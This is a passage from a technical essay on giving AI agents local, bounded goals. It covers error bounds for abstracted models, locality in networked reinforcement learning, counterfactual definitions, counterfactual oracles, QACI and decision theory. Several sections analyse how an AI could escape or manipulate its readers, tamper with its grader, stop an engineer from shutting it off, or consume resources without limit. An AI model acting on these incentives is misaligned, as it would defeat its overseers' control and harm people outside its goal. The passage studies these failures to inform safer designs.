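V* is the highest expected total reward any policy can achieve, and V is what the agent actually gets from the policy that looked best in the approximate model. h is the number of steps, and |R| is the largest absolute reward at any one step. The worst prediction error, ε, is the largest gap between the true and predicted distributions at any time and after any history. The gap is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. For example, if the true chance of a dry pipe is 30% and the forecast is 30.5%, the gap is 0.005 for "dry" plus 0.005 for "not dry", or 0.01.

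With |R| = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound grows much faster than the amount at stake:

| Steps | Bound on the loss | Largest loss possible under any policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,440 | 41,472 | 2,880 |

At 10 steps, the bound rules out nine-tenths of the possible range. At 100 steps it rules out nothing, because total reward always lies between −100 and 100. In general, the bound is useless once h reaches 1/ε. A controller that acts every minute for a day would need an ε below 0.00007 to guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the range.

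The bound grows with the square of the number of steps, h, because the agent has h chances to make a wrong forecast, and each one can put the region in a state the agent did not plan for, affecting up to h rewards. The factor of 2 allows for the agent overrating the policy it chose and underrating the best one. Using a single reward at the deadline, such as 1 for a living crop and 0 for a dead one, leads to the same problem. By the same reasoning, the loss is then at most h × ε, but the agent can lose at most 1, so the bound again becomes useless at 100 steps.

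The bound also depends on the worst history, however rare it is. If a forecast is perfect except after a freak hailstorm, when it is completely wrong, ε is 2 and the bound is useless. Congeduti and colleagues think an average over histories might work better than the maximum, but leave this to future work.

Neural networks normally learn by reducing an average error called cross-entropy. A related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a forecast is from the true distribution. Congeduti and colleagues show that √(2 × divergence) can replace the gap in their bound. So a divergence of 0.00005 guarantees a gap of at most 0.01, and guaranteeing a gap ten times smaller requires a divergence a hundred times smaller. But the bound requires a low divergence after every history, while training reduces only the average.

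That average comes from histories in which the agent acted at random, and a planning agent may seek out different ones. Suppose the training data contain almost no days on which the controller drew 900 litres, and the forecast for such days is too optimistic. The average error is still tiny, but the controller is likely to choose 900 litres because of the optimistic forecast.

### Three experiments

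Congeduti and colleagues tested whether the average error still predicts the loss in practice. They saved the network's forecast at several stages of training, calculated the best policy for each forecast, and ran each policy in the full simulation.

In the first test, the rover had six steps to reach a target worth 10 and lost 0.5 whenever it failed to move. The satellite tried to send a plan when its battery was below a threshold, but sometimes failed. After six passes through 10,000 samples, the forecast had almost stopped improving and the rover's policy was very close to the best possible. Lower average errors went with smaller losses. This also held when the satellite acted at random or followed its threshold rule without fail. The theoretical bound for this test is 2 × 36 × 10 × ε, or 720ε. If the rover can collect the 10 only once, its total lies between −3 and 10, so the bound is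 informative only if ε is below about 0.018.

The traffic test had four intersections. The agent controlled the lights at one of them for four steps and tried to keep the number of waiting cars low, so it had to forecast arrivals from the north and east. Cars that left to the south or west could return, so future arrivals depended on the agent's past decisions. The policy improved considerably during training. Congeduti and colleagues compared the agent's performance with two measures of average error, and one of the correlations was 0.638.

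In the third test, two firefighters protected three houses in a row for four steps. A fire spread to an unattended neighbouring house with probability 0.9. The agent saw only two of the houses and had to forecast the state of the third and what its colleague would do. This took 100,000 samples, and performance again improved as the errors fell.

The results are encouraging, but this kind of correlation is weak evidence. Each test compared successive stages of one network's training, and almost any sensible measure of error falls during training while performance rises. Four to six steps are also too few to show whether small errors build up over a long task.

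### Cutting far enough away

Designers don't need a forecast if they include enough of the surroundings. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) studies a network of places, each with its own state, action and reward. A place's next state depends on its own action and on the current states of that place and its immediate neighbours. Its policy depends only on its own state, and its reward lies between 0 and r. A reward t steps ahead is discounted to γᵗ of its value, where γ is below 1.

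Suppose someone changes everything more than k links away from the greenhouse. The change can move inward by only one link per step, so it cannot affect the greenhouse's reward before step k + 1. From then on it can change each reward by at most r. Adding up the discounted changes gives

rγᵏ⁺¹ + rγᵏ⁺² + … = r/(1 − γ) × γᵏ⁺¹

This is the largest amount by which the change can alter the value of any starting state and action. Qu, Wierman and Li call such a pattern exponential decay, because each extra link multiplies the limit by γ. With r = 1, the figures are:

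| γ | Links included (k) | Largest change in value | Highest possible value | Places included on a square grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 1.09 | 10 | 1,681 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 0.09 | 10 | 7,921 |
| 0.99 | 458 | 0.99 | 100 | 840,889 |

The last column assumes that each place has eight neighbours, as in the Game of Life. With γ = 0.99, k = 458 is the smallest radius that brings the limit below 1.

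Within these limits, it makes no difference whether the designers average over outside states with any weights or set every outside variable to an arbitrary value. Cutting by distance needs no forecast but may need an enormous region, whereas influence-based abstraction can use a small region if the forecast is good. Qu, Wierman and Li's learning algorithm keeps a table with an entry for every combination of states and actions in the neighbourhood. If the places form a line and each has two states and two actions, the table has 64 entries for k = 1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for k = 20.

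Discounting can also defeat the purpose of the goal. If the controller acts every minute and γ is 0.99, a living crop at the end of the day counts for 0.99¹⁴⁴⁰ of its value, or about half a millionth. The discount that makes the distant village negligible therefore makes the crop negligible too. A goal with a fixed deadline of h steps needs no discounting, because nothing more than h links away can affect it in time. Ignoring everything beyond that distance introduces no error, but for a day of one-minute steps, the controller must still consider everything within 1,440 links.

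### What one long link does

The argument requires that influences reach the region only through a chain of neighbours. Suppose the designers divide the valley into a line of places 100 metres apart, use one-minute steps, and assume that nothing travels more than one place per minute. A village five kilometres away is then 50 links from the greenhouse. With k = 20 and γ = 0.9, the designers leave the village out and expect an error of at most 1.09.

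However, the village and the greenhouse share a water pipe. When villagers open their taps, the pressure at the greenhouse can fall within seconds. The village can therefore affect the greenhouse's reward from the next step on, and the error can be as large as γ/(1 − γ) = 9 out of a possible 10.

The designers can restore the guarantee by adding the pipe to the graph as a link. The village then becomes a neighbour, and the region has to include everything within 19 links of the village, which increases its size from 41 places to 80. A hub enlarges the region even more. If every place in the valley connects to one electricity grid, no two places are more than two links apart, so a radius of two takes in the whole valley. Qu, Wierman and Li acknowledge that their method gains nothing on very dense networks, and they expect any solution to need further assumptions.

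Policies that use distant information have a similar effect. According to *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026), if policies use information from up to m links away, an influence can travel m + 1 links per step. The limit then shrinks by a factor of only γ^(1/(m + 1)) per link. If each controller in the valley reads sensors two links away, the designers need roughly three times the radius for the same accuracy.

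Other recent work extends the result or reduces the computation needed to use it. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) establishes exponential decay for agents that must respect constraints and whose policies depend on one another. In *Causality Meets Locality* (2025), Liang, Shi and colleagues reduce the number of variables in the neighbourhood. They keep those that directly affect the agent's reward, then the variables that affect those, and so on. The greenhouse model would keep the reservoir's level but might drop its water temperature. Leaving out the remaining variables at most doubles the error limit, so in the example with k = 44 it rises from 0.09 to at most about 0.17.

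### Results without discounting

Many systems have to perform well indefinitely, so their designers care about the average reward per step. Distance alone then doesn't limit the effect of an outside influence, because an influence from far away can arrive late and still count in full. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows that such problems can encode puzzles known to be hard, such as colouring a map so that no neighbouring areas match. Exponential decay of influence with distance therefore cannot hold in general.

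It does hold if the places influence one another weakly enough. Qu, Lin and colleagues measure the influence of one place on another as how much a change in the first can alter the probabilities of the second's next state. For each place, they add up the influences of its neighbours and of its own state and action. If no total exceeds some ρ below 1, changing everything beyond k links alters a value by at most r/(1 − ρ) × ρᵏ⁺¹. For example, if a place's own state and action contribute 0.4 and each of its two neighbours contributes 0.2, then ρ = 0.8. With r = 1 and k = 20, the value changes by at most about 0.05. If each neighbour contributes 0.3 instead, the total is 1 and the theorem no longer applies.

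Weak influence also lowers the limit with discounting, because each additional link then multiplies the limit by ργ. For ρ = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the limit at 20 links falls from 1.09 to about 0.004.

The condition is a poor fit for goals that can fail permanently. A dead crop will stay dead at the next step, while a healthy one may have a 99% chance of being alive. The crop's own state therefore contributes at least 0.99 to the total, which leaves less than 0.01 for the pipe, the weather and everything else. The learning algorithm's guarantee also assumes that the system can always return to any of its states. These assumptions suit traffic and wireless networks, which recover from temporary problems, better than they suit a greenhouse.

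A condition that covers every possible policy may also be stricter than necessary. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (2026) ties the rate of decay to the policy in use and gives each agent a locally computable test of whether k links are enough. In the general case, however, agents can't compute the simplified values in the analysis from local information alone.

A larger neighbourhood is not always better in practice. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, simulated up to 64 machines that needed maintenance, each affected by the health and recent repairs of its neighbours. Each machine's controller learned from a summary of its neighbourhood. For machines in a line, a summary of 16 numbers gave an average reward of 0.676 with a radius of one link but only 0.392 with a radius of three. With 32 numbers, the larger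 radius matched the smaller one. On a square grid, radii of two and three needed 64 numbers to match a radius of one. A larger radius never did better in these comparisons, and it did worse when the summary was too small to hold the extra information.

### Several regions with separate controllers

Suppose every region has its own controller, and each treats the others as part of its outside. Congeduti and colleagues point out that their bound then applies to every controller at once. If each controller's policy is the best given its forecast, none can gain more than 2h²|R| × ε by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

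Zhang and colleagues show that the joint result may still be poor, using an example of two agents that share a reward. Each agent chooses a or b. The reward is 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. When both choose b, either one would lose by switching alone. If each initially chooses a with probability below one-third, learning by small improvements leads both to b. Perfect forecasts would not help, since each agent already predicts the other correctly.

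In another of their examples, an agent cannot see its neighbour's state. It chooses "left" half the time and earns 2/3 on average, although choosing "left" a quarter of the time would earn 10/13. A slightly higher chance of "left" helps in one hidden state and does equal harm in another, so the agent finds no small change worth making. Zhang and colleagues prove that a strong enough bonus for acting randomly prevents agents from getting stuck this way. The agents then approach the best policy for the reward plus the bonus, which may differ from the best policy for the reward alone.

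### Finite signal speed

Physics offers an exact version of cutting by distance. No influence travels faster than light, so what happens at a point after a time t depends only on the present state of everything within a distance ct, where c is the speed of light. To predict a region of radius R for that long, one needs the present state of everything within R + ct of its centre. If one knows only the present state of a ball of radius R, one can predict only a smaller ball inside it, which shrinks at the speed of light and vanishes after a time R/c. For a greenhouse with a radius of 10 metres, R/c is about 33 billionths of a second.

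Physicists therefore usually combine the initial state of the inside with conditions at its boundary for the whole period, such as the temperature of the greenhouse glass from dawn to dusk.

Like the Game of Life, the networks described above limit how fast influence can spread. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs*, rely on this limit to model a neighbourhood of k links using the present states and actions within k + 1 links. The limit holds however strongly the places interact, and it requires no discounting. But it gives only the earliest time an influence could arrive, not how strong it will be.

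An influence can also be negligible when there is no useful limit on how fast it spreads. In the standard equation for heat flow, a warm patch of ground immediately raises the temperature everywhere, but by amounts that shrink extremely fast with distance. In ordinary soil, hardly any of the effect gets further than a metre in a day. Designers with a one-day goal can therefore end their model of the soil a metre or so from the greenhouse wall and assume almost anything about the ground beyond. They still need a forecast for the pipe, however far away the village is.

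## Defining counterfactuals inside a region

To decide whether to open the valve, the greenhouse controller has to work out what would happen if it did and if it didn't. A causal cut-out gives it a model to reason with, but it also needs a rule for changing one thing in that model while keeping the rest. That rule must specify what happens to the world beyond the boundary.

### Surgery on a causal graph

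The standard rule comes from Pearl, who describes an intervention in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* as surgery on a set of equations. For example, a circuit contains a multiplier that sets Y = 2X and an adder that sets Z = Y + 1. To find out what happens if someone forces Y to 0, we replace the multiplier's equation with Y = 0 and keep the adder's equation. Then Z = 1, and X is unchanged. Algebra alone doesn't show which equation to replace, because Y = 2X can equally be written X = Y/2, but the circuit diagram shows which component enforces each equation. The method assumes that the components are independent mechanisms, so changing one doesn't affect how the others work.

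In the greenhouse, suppose that half of all days are hot, and that the controller opens the valve on 90% of hot days and 10% of mild ones. The crop's chance of surviving the day is:

| | Valve open | Valve shut |
|---|---|---|
| Hot day | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Mild day | 1.0 | 0.9 |

In the records, the crop survives on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 82% of the days when the valve is open, and on 83% of the days when it is shut. Watering looks slightly harmful because the controller waters mostly in the heat. Surgery removes the arrow from the weather to the valve and leaves every other mechanism alone, so the valve's setting no longer carries any information about the heat. Forcing the valve open gives a survival rate of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 90%, and forcing it shut gives 55%. A randomised experiment is a physical version of the same surgery, in which a coin flip, for example, decides whether the valve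 opens instead of the weather.

Answering a question about one particular day also requires using what happened that day. Suppose yesterday was hot, the valve was open and the crop survived. To work out whether the crop would have died with the valve shut, we hold fixed both yesterday's heat and whatever made this crop hardy enough to survive. If every crop that can survive a hot day dry can also survive it watered, then 0.2 / 0.8, or a quarter, of the crops that survive watered would have survived dry. The probability that yesterday's crop would have died is therefore 75%, compared with 80% for hot days in general with the valve shut.

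Surgery is attractive for bounded goals because these calculations use only the weather, the valve and the crop, not the village.

### Whether a counterfactual needs a boundary

Pearl remarked that causation disappears from a model of the entire universe because nobody is left outside to intervene. If he is right, even an agent with unlimited memory would need a boundary to have counterfactuals and compare its options.

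An example in *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* seems to support this. If a power supply pushes a fixed current of 1 milliamp through a resistor, an engineer will say that the current causes a drop of 1 volt. If the supply instead holds the voltage at 1 volt, it seems natural to say that the voltage causes the current. The resistor obeys the same law, voltage = current × resistance, in both cases. But doubling the resistance would double the voltage with the first supply and halve the current with the second. So what would happen if the resistance doubled depends on the boundary condition, here whether the supply fixes the current or the voltage, as well as on the resistor.

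But we can answer it by adding the power supply to the model, and there is no obvious point at which enlarging the model further would make the question unanswerable. The Game of Life shows that surgery still makes sense when the model covers everything. If we flip one cell of a complete grid at step 10 and apply the rules from there, the result is definite, because the rules run forwards in time and determine which cells to recompute. But the complete model has no explanation for the flip, since nothing on the grid could have caused it.

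Pearl could reply that overriding the rules for one cell treats that cell as controlled from outside, and that this brings back a boundary. That seems correct, but the boundary encloses only the change, and ten steps later the flipped cell may have altered 441 cells. A counterfactual has to override the ordinary rules somewhere, but how far to follow the effects is a separate choice. For a bounded goal, the designers have to make that choice when they define the region.

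### Small miracles

The philosopher David Lewis built his account of counterfactuals, set out most fully in 1979, around a broken law of nature. Roughly, "if the valve had been shut at noon, the crop would have died" is true if the crop dies in whichever possible worlds with the valve shut at noon are most like ours. If our world is deterministic, those worlds match it exactly until shortly before noon, when a small, local violation of our laws occurs, such as a relay failing for no reason. After this violation, which Lewis called a miracle, the laws hold again.

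His ranking of worlds puts avoiding large, widespread miracles first, maximizing the extent of exact match with our world second, and avoiding small miracles third. A tiny miracle is therefore acceptable if it keeps the whole past as it was. A second miracle that brought the world back to its actual course would be large, because within minutes the shut valve would have changed the soil, the controller's log and the pressure in the pipe, and the miracle would have to correct every trace.

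Surgery and small miracles usually give the same answer in simple cases, but neither fully determines when the change starts. "If somebody had shut the valve today" does not specify a time, unlike "if the valve had been shut at noon". Choosing the longest possible match with actual history would then mean supposing that the valve was shut in the last minute before the deadline, when shutting it would do no harm. Hardly anyone asking the question would mean that. Pearl's method requires a similar choice, because a model with one-minute steps has 1,440 valve variables for the day and someone must decide which ones to set.

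The size and form of the change are also open. *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* considers what it would take to make a sunny day cloudy. Occasionally one could add a cloud while nobody was looking, but usually many physical changes would fit the words, or none would. A cloud that appeared from nowhere would shade the greenhouse and do little else, whereas a natural cloud would come with cooler air and a forecast that the controller would have read at dawn. The post treats everyday counterfactuals as a way of using known regularities, such as that rain spoils picnics. A grower can get by with that, but a designer who writes a counterfactual into a machine's goal has to specify which kind of cloud is meant.

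The two accounts can differ most in how they treat events outside the region. Suppose an alarm rings in the grower's house whenever the valve fails to open on a hot day, and the grower then comes over with a hose. On Lewis's account, the grower's behaviour follows from the laws after the miracle, so the crop would have survived. A cut-out that keeps the day's recorded boundary condition, "nobody came in", implies that the crop would probably have died. It can match Lewis's answer only if its boundary condition is a rule for how the outside responds, instead of a list of what actually crossed the boundary. The list may be useful for finding what the controller contributed without help, and the rule for finding what difference its action made.

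A short deadline makes it safer to hold events outside the region fixed. Even a slight disturbance of the air eventually changes the weather, which is why meteorologists put the limit of detailed forecasting at around two weeks. Designers can therefore keep the actual weather in a counterfactual about one afternoon, but not in one about next summer.

### An oracle that earns its score in secret

Some proposals use a bounded counterfactual as the goal. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI system that can act only by answering questions. They assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead its readers to release it. Rewarding it for accurate forecasts wouldn't make it safe, because an answer can influence the events it describes.

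In their design, the user asks for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's future profit, and the oracle stores its answer, o, where nobody can see it. A random draw then decides what happens. Usually the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then does the user read the answer. Occasionally the draw produces an "erasure". Nobody ever reads the answer, an automatic system waits to learn F, and the oracle receives a score for accuracy. The reward is

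R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. The answer affects the reward only when there is an erasure, so the best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads it. Since F can't then depend on o, the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

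Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies whose profits, if nobody saw a prediction, would be 25, 24 and so on down to 0. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, publishing a prediction of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8. An oracle scored on published predictions could be exactly right only by predicting 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle was a small neural network that learned only from erasures, when nobody saw its prediction. Its error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. The profit formula implies that a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle would have an average squared error of about 19 on published predictions.

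This design needs no miracle, because the alternative world sometimes occurs. The random draw sets when the change starts and how large it is, like a coin toss in a randomised experiment. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the actual and counterfactual worlds as two linked copies of one causal graph. The reward depends only on the counterfactual copy, so the system has no incentive to influence the actual one. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the system's planning model. Users can then read every answer, but the answers depend on how well the model describes a situation that never arises.

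The designers need to locate only the stored answer, everyone who could read it and the instrument that measures F, and keep them apart during an erasure. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post by Wei Dai, translates this into machine learning. A random draw selects some questions as training examples only after the system has answered them, so the system can't behave differently in training and in use. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that the grader is still a physical machine and that a capable system might tamper with it. Dai at first thought that a simple enough grader would make this much less likely, but during the discussion came to think that training would have to produce a "rather unnatural kind of agent", one that acts as though it couldn't influence the correct answer even if it could.

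The main weakness is that the oracle's answers describe a world in which nobody reads them. This is a drawback for any question about what will happen once people know the answer, though it is an advantage for warnings. If the oracle gives the crop a 90% chance of dying tonight, the grower can act on the forecast and prevent the loss. Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

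The erasure must also remove every similar answer, including those from other people's oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against responding to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. A commenter on Dai's post noted that this could happen by accident if several groups built oracles and used separate random draws to decide when to erase their answers. Suppose two identical oracles each have a 1% chance of erasure, and the public reacts to whichever prediction it sees. When one oracle's answer is erased, people still read the other's 99% of the time. By the formula above, both oracles then predict about 10.4 for the company that would have made 6, which is almost the self-confirming figure. Using a single random draw to decide erasure for both would bring the prediction back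 to 6.

### A different question in the same file

The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, is a proposal from the research organisation Orthogonal for defining an AI's goal through a counterfactual. A computer generates a very large random file, the "question". A person looks at it and, about a week later, saves an "answer". The designers start the AI only after the answer is saved. Its goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question file had contained something else, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.

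A week is short, so the person can answer with another question, and the AI must work out the reply to that too. This lets the person pass notes from one imagined week to the next. The process ends when a reply contains a mathematical formula for scoring actions, and the AI then looks for an action with a high score.

Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, define the change with a pair of programs. One program splits a complete state of the world, w, into the question q and a record τ of everything else. The other program puts them back together:

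w = g(q, τ) and w′ = g(q′, τ)

Here q′ is a different question of the same length, and w′ is the altered world. Leake and Persson then run the laws of physics forwards from w′ and find the answer in the same way. Many pairs of programs could do this, so they give more weight to simple and fast ones, and to those whose altered worlds share more of their past with the real world. This last weighting resembles a numerical version of Lewis's similarity between worlds.

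The definition has to locate the question, the answer and the AI, which occur in that order. Because the person finishes answering before the AI starts, the AI can't influence the answer. The definition also has to locate our world among all the universes a computer could simulate, and a copy of Wikipedia might identify it. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* argues that blocks of data are easier targets than physical things such as diamonds, which are hard to define in a way that survives a change in physical theory. The question's length also rules out coincidences. A one-gigabyte file has 8 billion bits, so the chance that a random file of the same size matches it is 1 in 2 to the power of 8 billion.

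Deliberate or automatic copies can lead the plan to locate the wrong data, which is its main danger. *QACI*, an earlier post on the problem, distinguishes "naive" mislocations from adversarial ones. A naive mislocation might pick out a backup of the question that the person never opens, so changing it has no effect on the answer. Changing the right file can also fail if the computer stores a checksum, a short code it uses to detect damaged files. The checksum is part of τ, which stays fixed, so it no longer matches the altered question and the computer won't open the file. A more sophisticated program could correct the checksum too, but someone would have to decide where the corrections stop. The post suggests a solution for questions produced by a quantum random generator. If every quantum outcome occurs in some branch of the universe, the altered world could be the branch where the generator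 produced the other question, and the checksum would match.

Adversarial mislocation is harder to prevent. A later AI or an alien civilisation could take control of the goal by filling its surroundings with fake questions and answers that are easier to find than the real ones. Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* proposes choosing the matches closest in time and marking genuine answers with a code that would be very hard to forge. The dialogue leaves open whether these measures would be enough, and what to do if somebody launches a dangerous AI during one of the imagined weeks.

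QACI is only partly a local goal. The interval covers one room for one week, but finding that room requires a definition that ranges over entire universes. Nobody could do the calculation, so Leake relies on the AI to make good guesses, much as people guess what a friend is thinking without simulating the universe. One commenter suspected that an AI would have to be strongly superintelligent for the plan to work at all.

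### Copies and predictors outside the region

Cutting the arrows into an action in a causal graph assumes that everything the action doesn't cause can stay as it was. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one program, in separate rooms, each choose whether to cooperate. A copy that makes this assumption treats the other's choice as fixed and refuses, because refusing is better whatever the other does. Both copies therefore refuse, though both would do better if both cooperated.

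Suppose two greenhouses draw on the same reservoir and run identical controllers under identical conditions. The chance that the first greenhouse's crop survives is as follows, and the second greenhouse's chances mirror it:

| | Second draws 300 litres | Second draws 900 litres |
|---|---|---|
| First draws 300 litres | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| First draws 900 litres | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Surgery on the first valve does not change the second, and 900 litres is better in both columns. The second controller also selects 900 litres by the same calculation, so each crop has a 50% chance. If the program had selected 300 litres, each crop would have had a 90% chance.

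A better forecast wouldn't help, because the first controller may already predict correctly that the second will draw 900 litres. The mistake, if it is one, is to keep that prediction fixed while supposing that the same program chose differently in the first greenhouse. The program causes both choices, but the surgery cuts the link between the program and the first valve. Influence-based abstraction has the same limitation, because its guarantee assumes that other agents' policies are fixed, whereas a copy's policy changes with the agent's own.

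Defenders of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by this kind of surgery, accept the result because the first controller cannot affect the second valve, and 900 litres is better whatever the second controller does. The designers, however, choose the program for both greenhouses, so they should apply ordinary causal surgery to the program itself, which favours 300 litres.

A predictor creates the same problem without a second greenhouse. Suppose the reservoir's manager simulates the controller each morning and allots it 1,000 litres if the simulated controller draws 300, but only 350 if it tries to draw 900. By noon the allotment is in the past, so surgery on the valve leaves it unchanged. A controller that always prefers more water will therefore try to draw 900 litres and get only 350.

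Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced in 2017, applies the surgery to the computation instead. An agent using it treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and considers what would follow if that function had a different output everywhere it is computed. Both controllers and the one in the manager's simulation then draw 300 litres. A controller can reach this choice without knowing whether it is real or simulated, though not knowing does create a further problem.

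Critch observes that an agent using functional decision theory draws its boundary around every part of the world that runs the same function and counts them all as itself. But deciding whether two nearly identical programs run the same function requires drawing another boundary in the space of possible algorithms, with inputs, outputs, an inside and an outside. In Critch's view, functional decision theory therefore moves the boundary problem out of physical space without solving it.

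Suppose the second greenhouse runs a newer version of the program with an extra routine for frost. The two versions perform the same steps on a hot day but may disagree in winter. If r is the probability that the second controller's choice matches the first's, whichever option the first picks, then drawing 300 litres gives the first crop a survival chance of 0.4 + 0.5r, and drawing 900 gives it 0.95 − 0.45r. The smaller amount is better only if r is above about 0.58. Past records can show how often the two have agreed, but not whether they would still agree if the first did something it never does. There is also no accepted graph of how mathematical facts depend on one another, so there is no agreed place to cut. A program has only one possible output for a given input. Supposing a different output is like supposing that two numbers have a different sum, and someone has to specify which other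 mathematical facts would change with it.

The counterfactual oracle gives its designers a reason to use the causal cut, despite its effect on the two greenhouses. In *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, Michaël Trazzi pointed out that after each shutdown a nearly identical oracle will probably face a similar question. If the present oracle wants its successors to score well, it still has a motive to escape, and it can act on that motive through the answers people read. A commenter replied that this is a problem for an oracle that follows functional decision theory, and that the design seems to require a causal reasoner that cares only about its current question. Such an oracle disregards its successors' scores, just as each greenhouse controller treats the other's valve as fixed.

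## Checking whether a local goal leads to local behaviour

A controller that scores only its own crop still has a reason to change anything outside the greenhouse that affects the crop, and no reason to avoid harm that stays outside. In the earlier choice between 300 and 900 litres of water, if a living crop is worth 10, the larger amount adds only 0.2 to the controller's expected score. Suppose it also brings a 50% risk that the village runs dry, which the designers count as a loss of 30. The expected harm is then 15, or 75 times the benefit, but the controller still draws the 900 litres because its score doesn't include that harm.

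In general, the controller takes any action for which

v × Δp > 0

while the designers would want it to act only if

v × Δp > H

Here v is the value of success, Δp is the rise in its probability, and H is the expected harm outside the region. The local goal leaves this harm out of the score. A larger region would include some of it, so shrinking a region can make the behaviour worse. A deadline similarly leaves out harm that occurs after it. For example, emptying the reservoir in the last minute of the day doesn't lower the controller's score, although the village will need water in the morning.

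The controller could help the crop survive in ways other than watering it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an engineer will switch the controller off before dusk, which would halve the crop's chance of survival. Preventing this would raise the crop's overall chance of survival by up to 0.5 percentage points, so the controller has a reason to stop the engineer even though its goal includes nothing about engineers or its own survival.

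### Goals with a finite target

An agent may keep using up resources even when its goal is a fixed amount of something. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises his example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming more certain that there are really ten than by stopping. Bostrom calls the outcome infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns most available resources into equipment for its goal at people's expense. Arbital's broomstick likewise floods the workshop because it keeps trying to become more certain that it has met its goal.

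Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it has ten paperclips, and each recount halves its remaining doubt. The first recount adds 0.5 percentage points to the probability of success, and the tenth adds about 0.001. The total gain stays below one percentage point however many times the agent recounts, but an agent that cares about nothing else will keep recounting forever.

A small penalty for each recount fixes this example. If success is worth 1 and each recount subtracts 0.0001, the agent stops after six, because the seventh would add only about 0.00008. But the designers have to penalise everything the agent might use, because an agent penalised only for recounts will build better cameras instead.

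### Why different goals favour the same means

In a comment on *Locality of goals*, Wentworth used Markov blankets to suggest why agents with very different goals might want the same things. If a Markov blanket surrounds some part of the world, X, then X affects anything beyond the blanket only through a summary, f(X). Agents whose goals concern only things beyond the blanket therefore care about f(X) and nothing else in X, even if their goals differ.

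A greenhouse, a paper mill and a hospital downstream of a reservoir may have nothing else in common, but the reservoir affects each of them only through how much clean water it can deliver. All three therefore have a reason to control that quantity and no reason to care about anything else in the reservoir. If the reservoir holds 100 fish, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of living and dead fish, and the greenhouse controller is indifferent between any two that leave the water supply the same.

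Wentworth noted that this isn't quite Shimi's idea of locality, because it doesn't measure how close the goal is to the agent. But it matters for local goals, because nearly everything in the world is separated from the greenhouse by some blanket. Only a few summaries, such as water pressure and grid voltage, will therefore matter to the controller's goal, and the controller will treat the details behind them as free to change.

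The comment explains why agents with different goals care about the same quantities, but not why they would push those quantities in the same direction. A flood-defence agency also cares about the reservoir's level, but wants it low. The conclusion that most agents want more of a resource also requires the assumption that a surplus usually does no harm to their goals.

### A universe in two halves

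Turner's *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* describes a thought experiment in which an AI cannot affect people at all. A person lives in the left half of a universe and supplies a utility function to a powerful AI in the right half. Neither can observe or influence the other's half until the end of time. The total value is the sum of the value in each half.

If the AI uses something like causal decision theory, it has no incentive to kill the person or gain power over them. Its actions don't change what happens on the left, so that side only adds a constant to its expected utility.

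The lack of causal contact removes the incentive to interfere, even when value isn't additive. Suppose each half holds one of the last two stocks of the rare plant. The total value is no longer the sum of the values of the two halves, so the AI needs a forecast of the stock on the left, but it still can't gain by interfering with a stock it can't reach. When value is additive but the regions aren't causally separate, as in the village example, the incentive remains.

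Turner does not claim that separation solves the problem of giving an AI the right goal. Human values remain hard to specify, and if the person describes theirs incompletely, the AI will do badly by their real standards. An AI trained in the right half may end up pursuing something other than its training objective. Turner also sets aside agents that don't use causal decision theory. Such an agent might commit to making the right half as bad as possible by human standards unless the left half turns out exactly as it wants.

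Some commenters questioned how much the example shows. One pointed out that even an agent alone in its environment may want what Bostrom expects most agents to want, including self-preservation, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Turner agreed that these drives could remain. The example was meant to challenge the further inference that an AI with such drives must hurt people. That inference usually holds, but it depends on the environment.

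Another commenter argued that separation lowers the stakes only for someone who doesn't care about the right half. Suppose each half could be worth 100. In a shared universe, a badly specified AI might ruin both halves, a loss of 200, while in the divided one the loss is 100. If the right half is worth only 1 to the person, almost nothing is at risk, but almost nothing could have been gained either. Turner replied that an AI that can't kill you is still less dangerous than one that can, and that most mistakes would leave the right half merely worthless. Both points hold, since separation protects only the left half.

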